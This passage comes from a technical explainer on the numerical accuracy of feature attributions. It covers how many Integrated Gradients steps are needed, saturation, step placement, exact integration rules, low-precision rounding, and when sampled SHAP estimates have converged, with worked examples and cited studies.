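In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues advised using 20 to 300 steps, based on the models they had worked with, mostly image and text classifiers. They also tested an English-to-German translation system, attributing the probability of each piece of the German sentence to the English words. This took 100 to 1,000 steps, which they thought was because the network was highly nonlinear.

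Even for image classifiers, the lower end of that range can be far too small. Swain and Singhi measured the relative gap on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. With evenly spaced steps they got:

| Steps | Relative gap |
|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% |
| 32 | 37.4% |
| 64 | 16.6% |
| 128 | 6.6% |

On average, 128 steps missed the 5% target, even though 128 is well inside the recommended range. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes 50 steps as a common choice and uses 50 for Integrated Gradients in its comparisons.

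Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used Integrated Gradients to find the words that most influenced a language model's answer, so that they could show the model those words and ask it to improve its written explanation. To choose the number of steps, they tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500, measuring the convergence delta on 100 questions from each of three reasoning datasets for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the delta changed little beyond about 500 steps, so they used 500. Qwen's delta was more erratic and took longer to settle, so they used 1,000. They suggest that differences in architecture might be responsible but did not test this.

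These are useful starting points for similar models, but a delta that has stopped changing isn't necessarily close to zero. If it levels off at a substantial value, something other than the number of steps is probably causing the gap, such as rounding or a mistake in the comparison. The delta also doesn't test whether the words Wang and Atanasova selected were stable. They took the attributions' absolute values, summed them over the answer's tokens and kept the five highest-scoring words. Those words might have settled with far fewer than 500 steps, or they might still have been changing.

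Each token of an answer needs its own set of attributions, so a three-token answer at 500 steps takes 1,500 gradient calculations.

### Saturation

Evenly spaced steps suit many networks poorly because the score changes mostly on a short stretch of the line. For example, an image classifier might recognise a harvester while the picture is still quite dim. The score then saturates, meaning that brightening the picture further barely changes it.

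In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used 2,500 ImageNet photographs to measure how far along the line the logit of the correct class completes 90% of its rise. For the three image classifiers they tested, the average was 28% of the way along for Inception-v3, 38% for ResNet-50 and 49% for VGG-19. They used 200 evenly spaced steps on Inception-v3, so about 144 fell on the part of the line that accounts for the last 10% of the rise.

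With too few steps, a program can miss the part of the path where the score changes. If the input to 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is 12 instead of 3, the score still rises only as x goes from 0 to 1. With ten right-hand steps, the program evaluates the slope at 1.2, 2.4 and so on up to 12, where it is always zero, so the attribution comes out as 0 instead of 1.

The steps on the saturated part of the path still affect the attributions. Miglani and colleagues found that on Inception-v3, the attributions from this part were about 2.5 times as large in overall magnitude as those from the part where the score rose. This is possible because the score can stay flat even when its slopes for individual pixels are large. Brightening one pixel might raise the score while brightening another lowers it by the same amount. Over the saturated part these effects nearly cancel, but the pixels can still receive large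 positive and negative attributions.

Taking too few steps on the saturated part of the path can therefore cause large errors in the attributions of single pixels. The completeness gap can still be small, because these steps add little to the sum of the attributions.

Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the usual attributions with a version that stops where the score has completed 90% of its rise. The truncated attributions looked less noisy and did better in tests that removed the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels. But they add up to only 90% of the change in score and omit the part of the line that contributed most to the original attributions, so switching to them changes the method rather than reducing its integration error.

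The choice of score also affects saturation. If the score is a probability p instead of a logit, its slope is the logit's slope multiplied by p(1 − p), plus terms for the other classes. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so it can make the slopes very small on the saturated part of the path. A step count that is high enough for a logit may be too low for the corresponding probability.

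### Putting the steps where they are needed

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, keeps the number of steps fixed and moves them to where the slopes change fastest. It starts from an approximate upper bound on the error of the left-hand rule:

error ≲ ½ × Σ |s′(αₖ)| × (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)²

Each term is the area of one of the triangles described above. The error depends on how fast the slope changes, not how steep it is, since a single step gives the right answer for any constant slope. For x₁ in the product, s′ is 3 everywhere. With m equal steps the bound is 3/(2m), and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3/m, which is exactly the error of the left-hand rule.

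For a given number of steps, the bound is smallest when the density of steps is proportional to √|s′|. Steps should therefore be twice as close together where the slope changes four times as fast. For the product, s′ is constant, so equal steps are already the best choice.

RiemannOpt estimates |s′| from 200 photographs. For each photograph, it computes the gradients at 128 evenly spaced points and takes the differences between neighbouring gradients. It then averages the absolute differences over all pixels and photographs. An optimiser finds the positions that minimise the bound, and RiemannOpt reuses them for every other image. This works because the slopes changed in a similar pattern from image to image. With a black baseline, they changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the line, where the picture became bright enough for the network to recognise.

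For Integrated Gradients on Inception-v3, the method reduced the relative gap at every step count, but by less and less:

| Steps | Evenly spaced | RiemannOpt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 70.8% | 40.4% |
| 32 | 37.4% | 22.3% |
| 64 | 16.6% | 12.3% |
| 128 | 6.6% | 6.5% |

With 16 well-placed steps, the gap is still slightly larger than with 32 evenly spaced ones, so the saving is a little less than half. Swain and Singhi's claim of a fourfold saving comes from Blur IG, a variant whose path starts at a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. In Blur IG, 16 well-placed steps matched 64 evenly spaced ones because the slopes changed fastest near the end of the path. With 128 steps, better placement gains almost nothing on ordinary Integrated Gradients. For a smooth score, the midpoint rule is also a simpler improvement. Moving the steps of a left-hand rule reduces its error, but the error still shrinks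 like 1/m.

More steps may not help much if the path depends on them. Guided IG, another variant, chooses its path as it goes to avoid steep regions. Swain and Singhi point out that changing the number or position of the steps therefore also changes the path it takes in practice. Its relative gap was 79% with 16 steps and still 61% with 128, and RiemannOpt made almost no difference at 128.

Walker and colleagues place more steps where the score grows more. Their program first computes the score at evenly spaced points, then divides the gradient calculations among the intervals in proportion to the growth in each. In one example, it puts 31 of 50 steps in the first fifth of the line, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2. Fifty steps placed this way gave attributions as good as 600 evenly spaced ones.

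That saving applies to Integrated Decision Gradients, a different method from Integrated Gradients. It multiplies each slope by g′(α), the rate at which the score is changing at that point, so slopes from saturated stretches contribute almost nothing. The formula does not satisfy completeness, although Walker and colleagues claim it does, because the weighted slopes add up to the integral of g′(α)² instead of g′(α). For the product, g′ is 12α, so each feature gets 24 and the total is 48, although the score changes by only 6. The convergence delta can't be used to check this method, because even the exact attributions fail it.

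Walker and colleagues also tried their placement with ordinary Integrated Gradients and called the effect minor, but they judged it by adding or removing highly ranked pixels, which doesn't measure integration error. There is reason for caution, because the program rounds each interval's share of the steps to a whole number, so an interval in which the score barely grows can receive none. This does no harm when the method gives such intervals a weight near zero, but in ordinary Integrated Gradients they can hold most of the attribution, as Miglani and colleagues found.

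### A network with an exact rule

Feng and colleagues designed a network for which a short rule is exact, rather than looking for a better rule for existing networks. Their model, PolyGIN, is a graph neural network. It takes a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes, and repeatedly updates each node by combining its features with those of its neighbours. PolyGIN replaces the ReLUs that an ordinary graph neural network would use in each update with z + θz², where θ is learned during training. Its other operations are all linear.

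The score is therefore a polynomial in the input features. Squaring can at most double the degree of a polynomial, so after L updates the degree is at most 2ᴸ. The slopes along the line have degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature with m points is exact up to degree 2m − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough. With four updates, the score has degree at most 16, the slopes have degree at most 15, and eight points give the exact integral.

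The experiment agreed with this calculation, as eight points reduced the completeness gap to the level of rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Evenly spaced rules, including the trapezoidal rule, still left a visible gap when they used few points. Restricting the network to polynomials had little effect on accuracy. Across five datasets, PolyGIN scored less than one percentage point below the standard network on four and slightly above it on the fifth. It needed more training on some datasets, including one molecular dataset that took 800 passes through the data instead of 100.

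The guarantee covers only models of this kind. It no longer holds if the model contains even one ReLU. It also doesn't hold when explaining a probability instead of a logit, because converting logits to probabilities is not a polynomial operation. The number of points needed doubles with every update, so a network with ten updates would need 512. Feng and colleagues warn that repeated squaring can make the numbers inside a deep network grow very large, and they kept their networks fairly shallow.

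It is less clear whether exact integration made the explanations more useful. Feng and colleagues tested whether the highest-ranked nodes mattered to the prediction by scrambling the features of those nodes, or of all the others. Integrated Gradients with 50 points gave nearly identical results to the exact method on the same PolyGIN models. The main benefit of the exact method on these models was that it needed 8 gradients instead of 50, with no need to check whether 50 were enough.

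### Random points and low-precision arithmetic

Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients, averages over many reference inputs. For each sample, it draws one reference and one random point on the line from that reference to the input. This avoids computing a full integral for every reference, but with N samples the error shrinks only as 1/√N.

For the product, with (0, 0) as the only reference, a sample at a random α gives attributions that total 12α. These totals have the correct mean, 6, and a standard deviation of about 3.46. With 300 samples, the average total in Expected Gradients is typically off by about 0.2, or 3.3% of the change in score. The right-hand rule with 300 steps has an error of about 0.02, and Expected Gradients would need 30,000 samples to match it.

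*XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in language models. The paper used Expected Gradients to explain a measure of the model's uncertainty about an answer, the difference between an upper and a lower probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. On four questions about fictional medical conditions, the median gap was 0.065 with other training prompts as references and 0.64 with a single all-zeros reference. Both exceeded the paper's limit of 0.01.

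They then switched to Integrated Gradients in 32-bit arithmetic and used more points on each line. With one closely matched reference prompt per question, the largest of the four gaps fell to about 0.00001. For one question they also used 128 training prompts as references, and refined the integrals for five of them. The gap per reference then averaged 0.004, with a maximum of 0.025. They checked each reference separately before averaging. Adding points only on the lines that need them is a sensible way to save computation when there are many references.

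Achara and colleagues did not rerun Expected Gradients with a larger budget to see whether it would reach the same accuracy. They also checked the sum only on the four invented questions, so the size of the gap is unknown for the main experiment, which used 100 medical exam questions for each of two models.

That experiment also used 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for language models because it saves memory and time. The two main 16-bit formats are FP16, which cannot represent numbers above 65,504, and BF16, which covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but keeps fewer digits. In FP16, one of Achara and colleagues' calculations for Llama produced infinite or undefined values, which are at least easy to notice. The same calculation produced ordinary values in BF16.

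Rounding errors are harder to spot. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/256 apart. If a program stores α in this format and takes 1,000 steps, the 500 points in the second half of the line are rounded to about 128 different values. The scores and slopes are also rounded, so beyond some point adding steps no longer reduces the error. Storing α and adding up the slopes in 32-bit arithmetic adds very little overhead, even if the network itself runs in 16-bit. Rounding inside the network remains, but the earlier test of rerunning a few explanations at higher precision will show its effect.

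## If the sum is right, are the individual attributions right?

A correct sum doesn't guarantee correct attributions, because one feature's error can cancel another's. For example, take F = x₁² − x₂² + 1.1·x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the slopes are 2α, −2α and 1.1, so the exact Integrated Gradients attributions are 1, −1 and 1.1. The right-hand rule with four steps uses the slopes at α = ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, which average 0.625 instead of 0.5, so it gives 1.25, −1.25 and 1.1. The first two attributions are wrong, but the sum is still 1.1, the correct total.

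| Feature | Exact | Four steps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| x₂ | −1 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| x₃ | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

The completeness gap is zero, but x₁ now ranks above x₃, which contributes more. We can't tell from the gap that more steps would help, because it is zero with both one step, when the attributions are 2, −2 and 1.1, and a thousand. x₃ ranks first again only with more than ten steps.

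Since x₁ raises the score exactly as fast as x₂ lowers it, the total rate of change g′(α) is 1.1 everywhere, so every integration rule computes its integral exactly. In real networks, the features' effects rarely cancel exactly, but they nearly do on the saturated part of the path. Achara and colleagues warn of the same hidden errors in language models.

### Comparing approximate attributions with exact ones

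Measuring the hidden errors in practice requires exact attributions for comparison. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) obtains them for ReLU networks with an algorithm called ExactLine. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function as long as none of its ReLUs switches on or off. ExactLine finds every point on the line from baseline to input where a ReLU switches. These points divide the line into pieces, and the slopes are constant within each piece.

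The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time. As the input moves along the line, the number entering each ReLU in the first layer changes at a constant rate, so it crosses zero at most once. If it starts at q and ends at r, any crossing is a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along. The algorithm sorts these crossings, which divide the line into the first set of pieces. Within each piece, the layer's outputs also change at a constant rate, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation for the next layer. After the last layer, it finds each feature's slope at the midpoint of each piece, multiplies it by the change in that feature across the piece, and adds up the results for each feature.

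For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 3, the value of 1 − x falls from 1 to −2 and crosses zero a third of the way along the path. The function's slope is 1 over the first distance of 1 and 0 over the remaining distance of 2, so the attribution is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1. Two gradients give this exact answer, whereas 100 evenly spaced steps left an error of up to 2%.

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three image classifiers, convsmall, convmedium and convbig, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. For every test image, they computed the exact attributions against a black baseline, then approximated them with the left-hand rule. They used enough steps for the approximate attributions to add up to roughly the right total, as Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The approximations had a mean relative error of 24.95% for convsmall, 24.05% for convmedium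 and 45.34% for convbig.

These figures need some care because Sotoudeh and Thakur do not state how closely the sum had to match. If they allowed a loose match, a stricter check would have caught part of the error. They also don't explain how they averaged the errors within an image. If they averaged percentage errors over pixels, pixels whose exact attribution is close to zero would have counted heavily. Even so, choosing the number of steps by checking the sum left errors several times larger than the usual 5% target.

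A second experiment increased the number of steps until the attributions themselves were within 5% of the exact ones. The table gives the average number of steps each rule needed and the number of gradients in the exact calculation.

| Network | Exact | Left-hand | Right-hand | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| convmedium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| convbig | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

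The averages are somewhat too low because they leave out images that needed more than 1,000 steps. The trapezoidal rule needed 33%, 39% and 17% fewer steps than the left-hand rule on the three networks. But on every network, it was less accurate than both of the other rules for some images.

Accuracy did not improve steadily with the number of steps. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe "lucky guesses", such as a case where five steps gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a very poor one. The same happens with 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at input 3, where the midpoint rule gives 1.5 with two steps, exactly 1 with three and 0.75 with four. To avoid lucky guesses, Sotoudeh and Thakur accepted a step count only if the error stayed within 5% when they added up to five more steps. Anyone who stops adding steps as soon as the sum matches runs a similar risk, because the total can be right by luck while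 the individual attributions are still poor.

This is an old result on small networks, and no later study appears to have repeated it on larger ones. ExactLine took seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks but over an hour on large ImageNet networks. It also works only if the score is linear within each piece, which rules out probabilities and most current language models. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running it on a test set before deployment to find how many steps a particular network needs, then using that number with a rule that takes less computation.

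Exact attributions are easier to compute for some specially designed networks. Feng and colleagues computed them for their polynomial networks but did not use them to repeat this test. They also describe a result by Hesse and colleagues that, for networks without bias terms, a single gradient is enough to get exact attributions if the baseline is zero. In such a ReLU network, brightening the input multiplies every internal value by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off and the gradient stays the same along the whole line from the baseline to the input.

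### Methods that force the sum to match

Some methods produce the right total with any number of steps. The simplest remove the gap afterwards, either by rescaling the attributions, as in the earlier example of spending on a foreign part, or by spreading the difference equally over the features. For example, take F = x₁² + 1.1·x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline.

| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
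| Exact | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Right-hand rule, four steps | 1.25 | 1.1 | 2.35 |
| Rescaled | 1.117 | 0.983 | 2.1 |
| Gap spread equally | 1.125 | 0.975 | 2.1 |

Both corrections remove the gap, but they change x₂'s attribution from right to wrong and leave x₁ ranked first. Neither can fix a wrong order, because multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change their order.

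Sometimes a correction works. For the product x₁·x₂, the right-hand rule makes the same error on both features, so splitting the gap equally between them gives the exact answer for any baseline. Rescaling also works with a zero baseline, where it turns 3.3 and 3.3 into 3 and 3. But with the baseline (3, 1.99) from the earlier example, the ten-step attributions of −2.546 and 2.475 add up to −0.071 instead of 0.03. Rescaling multiplies them by about −0.42 and gives 1.08 and −1.05, both with the wrong sign. Choosing the right correction requires knowing how the error is distributed over the features, which can't be determined from the sum.

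Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, build the right total into every step (despite the similar name, this is not the Integrated Decision Gradients method discussed earlier). At each step along the line, IDGI measures the actual change in the score, d, and divides it among the features in proportion to their squared slopes. Feature i receives

d × gᵢ² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²),

where gᵢ is the slope with respect to feature i. The shares add up to d at each step, and the intermediate scores cancel when the steps are added together, so the total is right for any number of steps.

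On the three-feature function from the start of this section, IDGI gives 0.234, 0.234 and 0.632 with four steps, and 0.293, 0.293 and 0.513 with very many steps. Both sets add up to 1.1, although the four-step values are 20% to 23% away from the converged ones. Both differ from the exact Integrated Gradients attributions of 1, −1 and 1.1. IDGI gives x₂ a positive attribution even though x₂ lowers the score, because squares are never negative and so every attribution has the same sign as d.

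Yang and colleagues designed IDGI to remove what they call explanation noise, and they say numerical error is not their focus. They split each step into a movement along the gradient, which accounts for the change in the score, and a remaining movement, which leaves the score unchanged. They consider attributions from the remaining movement noise because those attributions explain no change in the prediction. This is debatable, since the attributions discarded in the three-feature example include two real effects, a rise of 1 from x₁ and a fall of 1 from x₂.

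IDGI seems to be good at finding pixels that raise a score. Yang and colleagues tested it on 11 ImageNet classifiers by starting from a black image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first. On all 11, the classifier's confidence recovered faster with IDGI's ranking than with that of Integrated Gradients. This result supports IDGI as a different attribution method, but it doesn't show that IDGI computes the integral more accurately. IDGI also loses a useful property, since the attributions for a sum of two models no longer equal the sum of their separate attributions. Yang and colleagues accept this because people usually want to explain a complex nonlinear model, not a linear combination of models.

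*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) applies a similar idea to the layers of a language model, to find where in the network the probability of a predicted word arises. Each layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final operation turns the last hidden state into probabilities. IG-Lens applies this operation to the hidden states after selected layers and credits each of those layers with the change in the word's probability since the previous selected layer. In theory, each change is an integral along a path through the hidden states, but it equals the probability at the end of that stretch of the path minus the probability at its start. Extra steps in between cancel out, so the number of steps "ceases to be an accuracy knob", as Nguyen puts it.

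The attributions to individual layers are therefore also free of integration error, but we can't infer this from the zero gap. In the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", IG-Lens attributes 0.959 of the probability of "capital" to layer 12 and 0.033 to layer 13. If a bug made the probability read out after layer 12 too low by 0.5, layer 12 would get 0.459 and layer 13 would get 0.533, but the total would still be right.

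Nguyen chose this design because existing methods whose layer contributions add up mostly do so for logits, not probabilities, and because ordinary gradients can give credit to a step on which the probability hardly moves. The drawback is that IG-Lens ignores how a layer affects the prediction through the layers above it. Nguyen acknowledges that the matching sum doesn't show whether the credited layer matters to the prediction, and proposes to test this by disabling layers and seeing whether the probability falls, but hasn't run that experiment in the paper.

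Some SHAP estimators also force the attributions to add up to the right total. For all of these methods, checking the total can catch a programming error, but it can't show whether the individual attributions have converged.

### Doubling the steps

A more direct test is to compute the attributions with m steps and again with 2m steps, then compare each feature's two values. For the three-feature function, the right-hand rule gives 1.25, −1.25 and 1.1 with four steps and 1.125, −1.125 and 1.1 with eight. The attributions of x₁ and x₂ each change by 0.125, which reveals errors that don't appear in the sum because they cancel.

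The size of the change can also be used to estimate the remaining error. If doubling the steps halves the error, the remaining error is as large as the change, here 0.125. Michiels and colleagues found this halving in the relative gap of their method on synthetic data with 100 features. With the midpoint rule and a smooth score, doubling the steps cuts the error to a quarter, so the remaining error is about a third of the change.

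For the right-hand rule, the comparison needs no extra gradients. The 2m points include all the points of the m-step calculation, so a program can run 2m steps and average every second slope to get the m-step result. The left-hand and trapezoidal rules also allow this reuse, but the midpoint and Gauss-Legendre rules need new points.

The correlation between the two sets of attributions can be high even when both are wrong. In the example, the attributions from four steps and eight steps have a correlation of 0.999 and the same feature order, but both wrongly put x₁ first. The relative distance between the two sets (the length of the difference vector divided by the length of the eight-step vector) is 9%, which is close to the true error of 10%.

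It is usually better to compare the changes with whatever difference matters to the user. The attribution of x₁ moved by 0.125, and its lead over x₃ with eight steps is only 0.025, so its rank is not settled. Wang and Atanasova needed only the five most influential words, so the relevant test for them would be whether 250 and 500 steps pick the same five.

*Explaining Explanations* (2020) offers another check on single features. If a feature's slope only rises, or only falls, along the line, its exact attribution lies between the left-hand and right-hand results. With four steps, this puts x₁'s attribution between 0.75 and 1.25 and x₃'s at exactly 1.1, so we can't tell which is larger. The proof covers a network with a single layer of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU. In a deeper network, a slope can rise and then return to its starting value, which makes the left-hand and right-hand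 results agree no matter how wrong they are.

Doubling the number of steps can also mislead. In the earlier ReLU example, the right-hand rule gave 0.9 with both 10 and 20 steps, though the completeness gap of −0.1 reveals the error.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) has a similar false plateau in its results for language models. Its main result, which used seven steps, is a difference in how similar certain attributions are to one another. The paper repeated the analysis with fewer steps:

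| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Stopping when two and three steps gave the same answer would have produced less than half of the final value. The result is much more stable from four steps onwards but is still drifting down at seven, so a run with 14 steps would be useful. It is safer to double the number of steps several times and also check the sum, which can reveal mistakes that more steps would not fix, such as a wrong reference value.

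### When the attributions settle before the sum

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) tracked both checks together in *GNN-VIEW*, which presents a tool for inspecting graph neural networks that forecast the weather and the ocean. They tested a weather model that takes in two recent states of the atmosphere, about 4.8 million numbers in all, and predicts the next one. Each explanation concerned one variable at one place, with the long-term average weather as the baseline. For 50 predictions chosen at random and 50 with especially large errors, they measured the completeness gap with m steps and the correlation between the attributions with m and 2m steps.

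With only four steps, the attributions recovered a median of 96% of the change for predictions with large errors, but for some predictions the gap exceeded 5%. The attribution maps were already stable at four steps. Maps computed with four and eight steps correlated well, as did their rankings of the input variables, and both also correlated well at every later doubling. Lucatelli and colleagues therefore made four steps the default to keep the tool fast, and recommend eight for users who run it on their own graphics processor.

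They also examined two forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020, treating the attributions with 64 steps as correct because these accounted for 99.99% of the change. Errors can cancel, so the sum alone doesn't justify this, but the agreement between successive doublings of the number of steps supports it. For the temperature forecast, four steps recovered 99.42% of the change and gave almost the same ranking of inputs. In the top ten, the humidity near the surface six hours earlier had swapped places with the temperature slightly higher up twelve hours earlier. Lucatelli and colleagues consider the swap minor given the two inputs' shares of the total attribution, but it is still an error in the ranking when the sum is off by only 0.6%.

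Four steps is few compared with the hundreds that image classifiers can need. One likely reason is that the weather model copies the latest value of each variable to its output and only has to predict the change, so much of the score depends linearly on the input. Because most of the 4.8 million attributions are close to zero, the correlations mainly reflect the few large ones, and the small ones could still be changing.

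Achara and colleagues found an even larger difference between the two checks. On their four invented medical questions, they compared Expected Gradients attributions computed with different numbers of samples. The table shows the medians for each type of reference input.

| Reference | Rank correlation | Relative distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other training prompts | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.065 |
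| Closely matched prompt | 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| All zeros | 0.984 | 0.338 | 0.643 |

With the all-zeros reference, the ranking of the words hardly changed, even though the attributions changed by about a third and their sum was far off. A ranking can stay the same despite large errors if the errors affect all the features similarly or if the features' attributions are far apart. Achara and colleagues also rank each word by the overall size of its attributions, ignoring their signs, so they are not ranking the numbers that should add up.

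How much accuracy is enough therefore depends on the claim. A claim about which word matters most only needs the ranking to stay stable over several doublings of the number of steps, but a claim that a word raised the model's uncertainty by 0.05 needs the value itself to have converged. Michiels and colleagues argue that the gap left by their method is unlikely to affect their results, because those depend only on how the attributions rank the features. That is plausible if the leading features are well separated, but a small gap can't confirm it. To confirm it, they could rerun the method with twice as many steps and compare the rankings.

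## When has a sampled SHAP estimate converged?

The two main sampling methods for Shapley values give attributions with the right total no matter how few samples they use, so the completeness gap can't show when to stop sampling. The variation among the samples gives an estimate of the error instead, because if they vary widely, their average could be far from the exact value.

### Why programs sample

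The formula for a feature's Shapley value compares v(S ∪ {i}) with v(S) for every set S of the other features. The sets S and S ∪ {i} together cover every subset of the n features, so an exact calculation can need up to 2ⁿ values of v, or 1,048,576 for twenty features. There are far fewer subsets than orderings because many orderings share the same subsets.

A million subsets is still a lot for one explanation. If v(S) is an average over 100 background rows, each subset takes 100 predictions, and the explanation takes about 105 million predictions. With ten features there are only 1,024 subsets, so it may be worth evaluating them all, but with thirty there are more than a billion.

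### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling averages each feature's contributions over a random sample of the orderings instead of all of them. Each ordering requires computing n − 1 new values of v, because the first and last values are the same for every ordering.

The contributions within each ordering add up to F(input) − F(baseline), so an average over any number of orderings has the right total, even if the individual attributions are wrong. For example, the SHAP values for F = x₁·x₂ with input (2, 3) and baseline (0, 0) are 3 and 3, but a single ordering gives either 0 and 6 or 6 and 0.

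The gap would be more informative if the program sampled separately for each feature. Musco and Witter (2024) note in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* that the first methods used a different sample of subsets for every feature. On the product, one sample per feature gives x₁ and x₂ each either 0 or 6, independently, so the total is 0, 6 or 12, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. With 100 samples per feature, the total is typically off by about 0.42. This gap reflects some of the sampling error, but that is a poor reason to choose the method, because it needs about twice as many values of v per sample.

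### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive function that best matches v, predicting v(S) as φ₀ plus the attributions of the features in S. Each subset's squared error gets the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten features, a subset containing one feature or nine has a weight of 0.1, and a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match those two exactly. This fixes φ₀ at v(∅) and forces the attributions to add up to v(all) − v(∅). With all the subsets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

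To save time, the program evaluates only a sample of subsets. It computes v(∅) and v(all), then draws other subsets with probabilities proportional to their weights and computes v for each. It then finds the attributions with the smallest squared error on the drawn subsets, subject to the sum constraint. This constraint makes the completeness gap zero again, whatever the sample size.

For the product, the only subsets to draw are {1} and {2}, and v is 0 for both. If the program draws only {1}, the best fit sets x₁'s attribution to 0, and the constraint then makes x₂'s attribution 6. If it draws {1} and {2} equally often, both attributions are 3. In general, x₁'s attribution is 6 times the fraction of draws that were {2}. This estimate has the same distribution as the one from permutation sampling.

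A small sample may not determine the attributions. If a model has three features and every draw happens to be {1}, the regression has no unique way to divide the remaining credit between the other two. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) argue in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP can't be unbiased, meaning right on average over repeated samples, because samples like this have no single answer to average.

The bias seems to matter little in practice. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built an unbiased version for comparison. It replaces one of the sampled averages in the regression with its exact value, and makes the attributions add up to the required total by spreading any gap equally over the features. In 250 runs of each version on one prediction from a census income model, nearly all the error came from random variation rather than bias. Across four datasets, the unbiased version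 needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as ordinary KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy.

### Standard errors

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average. In permutation sampling on the product, each ordering gives x₁ either 0 or 6, so the contributions have a standard deviation of 3. With M independent orderings, the standard error is 3/√M. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

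| Orderings | Standard error | 95% interval | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.6 | ±1.18 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | ±0.59 | 0 |
| 384 | 0.153 | ±0.30 | 0 |
| 38,400 | 0.0153 | ±0.03 | 0 |

Getting within 10% of the exact value with 95% confidence takes about 384 orderings, and getting within 1% takes a hundred times as many. The errors for x₁ and x₂ are always equal and opposite because the two attributions sum to a fixed total.

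In practice nobody knows the true standard deviation, so the program estimates it from the recorded contributions. This estimate can be badly wrong when there are very few orderings. The first three orderings of the product agree with probability ¼, and the estimated standard error is then zero even though the estimated attributions, 0 and 6, are wrong. A program should therefore take a minimum number of samples before it uses the estimated standard error to judge convergence.

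A 95% interval means that if the program repeated the sampling many times with the same model, input and background data, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the exact Shapley value for that value function. This applies to each feature separately, so in an explanation with twenty features, on average one interval will not contain the exact value.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give a bound that covers all the features at once. They use permutation sampling to rank the sentences that a search system has retrieved for a language model, with a small neural network as the value function. If v always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every attribution is within

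B × √(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

of its exact value. This holds for any number of orderings and doesn't require an estimate of the standard deviation, but it has to allow for the worst possible value function. For the product with 384 orderings, it guarantees only ±0.91. Chen and colleagues use 50 orderings for about ten sentences. With scores between 0 and 1, the bound is then ±0.49 at 95% confidence, and reducing it to ±0.05 would take about 4,800 orderings. The actual errors are probably much smaller, but the bound doesn't establish this, and Chen and colleagues themselves recommend more orderings than they used.

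### Pairing each sample with its opposite

In permutation sampling, following each ordering with its reverse often removes most of the sampling error. The two features in the product have only two orderings, so one ordering and its reverse give the exact answer.

This works whenever v contains no interactions among three or more features. If two features produce an effect only when both are present, the one that is added second gets all the credit. Reversing the order gives the credit to the other, so each averages half, which is its exact share. The SHAP manual had mentioned this property, but Mayer and Wüthrich found no published proof and supplied one. They also proved that, under the same condition on v, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the draws determine a unique solution, provided the program pairs each subset with its complement (the features it leaves out).

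Pairing is no longer exact with three-way interactions. For the product of three features, all equal to 1, with a zero baseline, the exact attributions are ⅓ each. The last feature in any ordering gets all the credit, so averaging an ordering with its reverse gives ½ to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one. Pairing still helps, because the variance of each attribution is half that from two independent orderings. But two pairs agree whenever they have the same middle feature, which happens a third of the time, so agreement between two runs is weak evidence that either is right.

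Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five features in which some attributions are exact and others are far off. The first two features interact only with each other, and the last three have a more complicated joint effect.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.112 | 0.600 | 0.784 |
| One pair of orderings | −0.815 | −0.183 | −1.552 | 1.481 | 0.343 |

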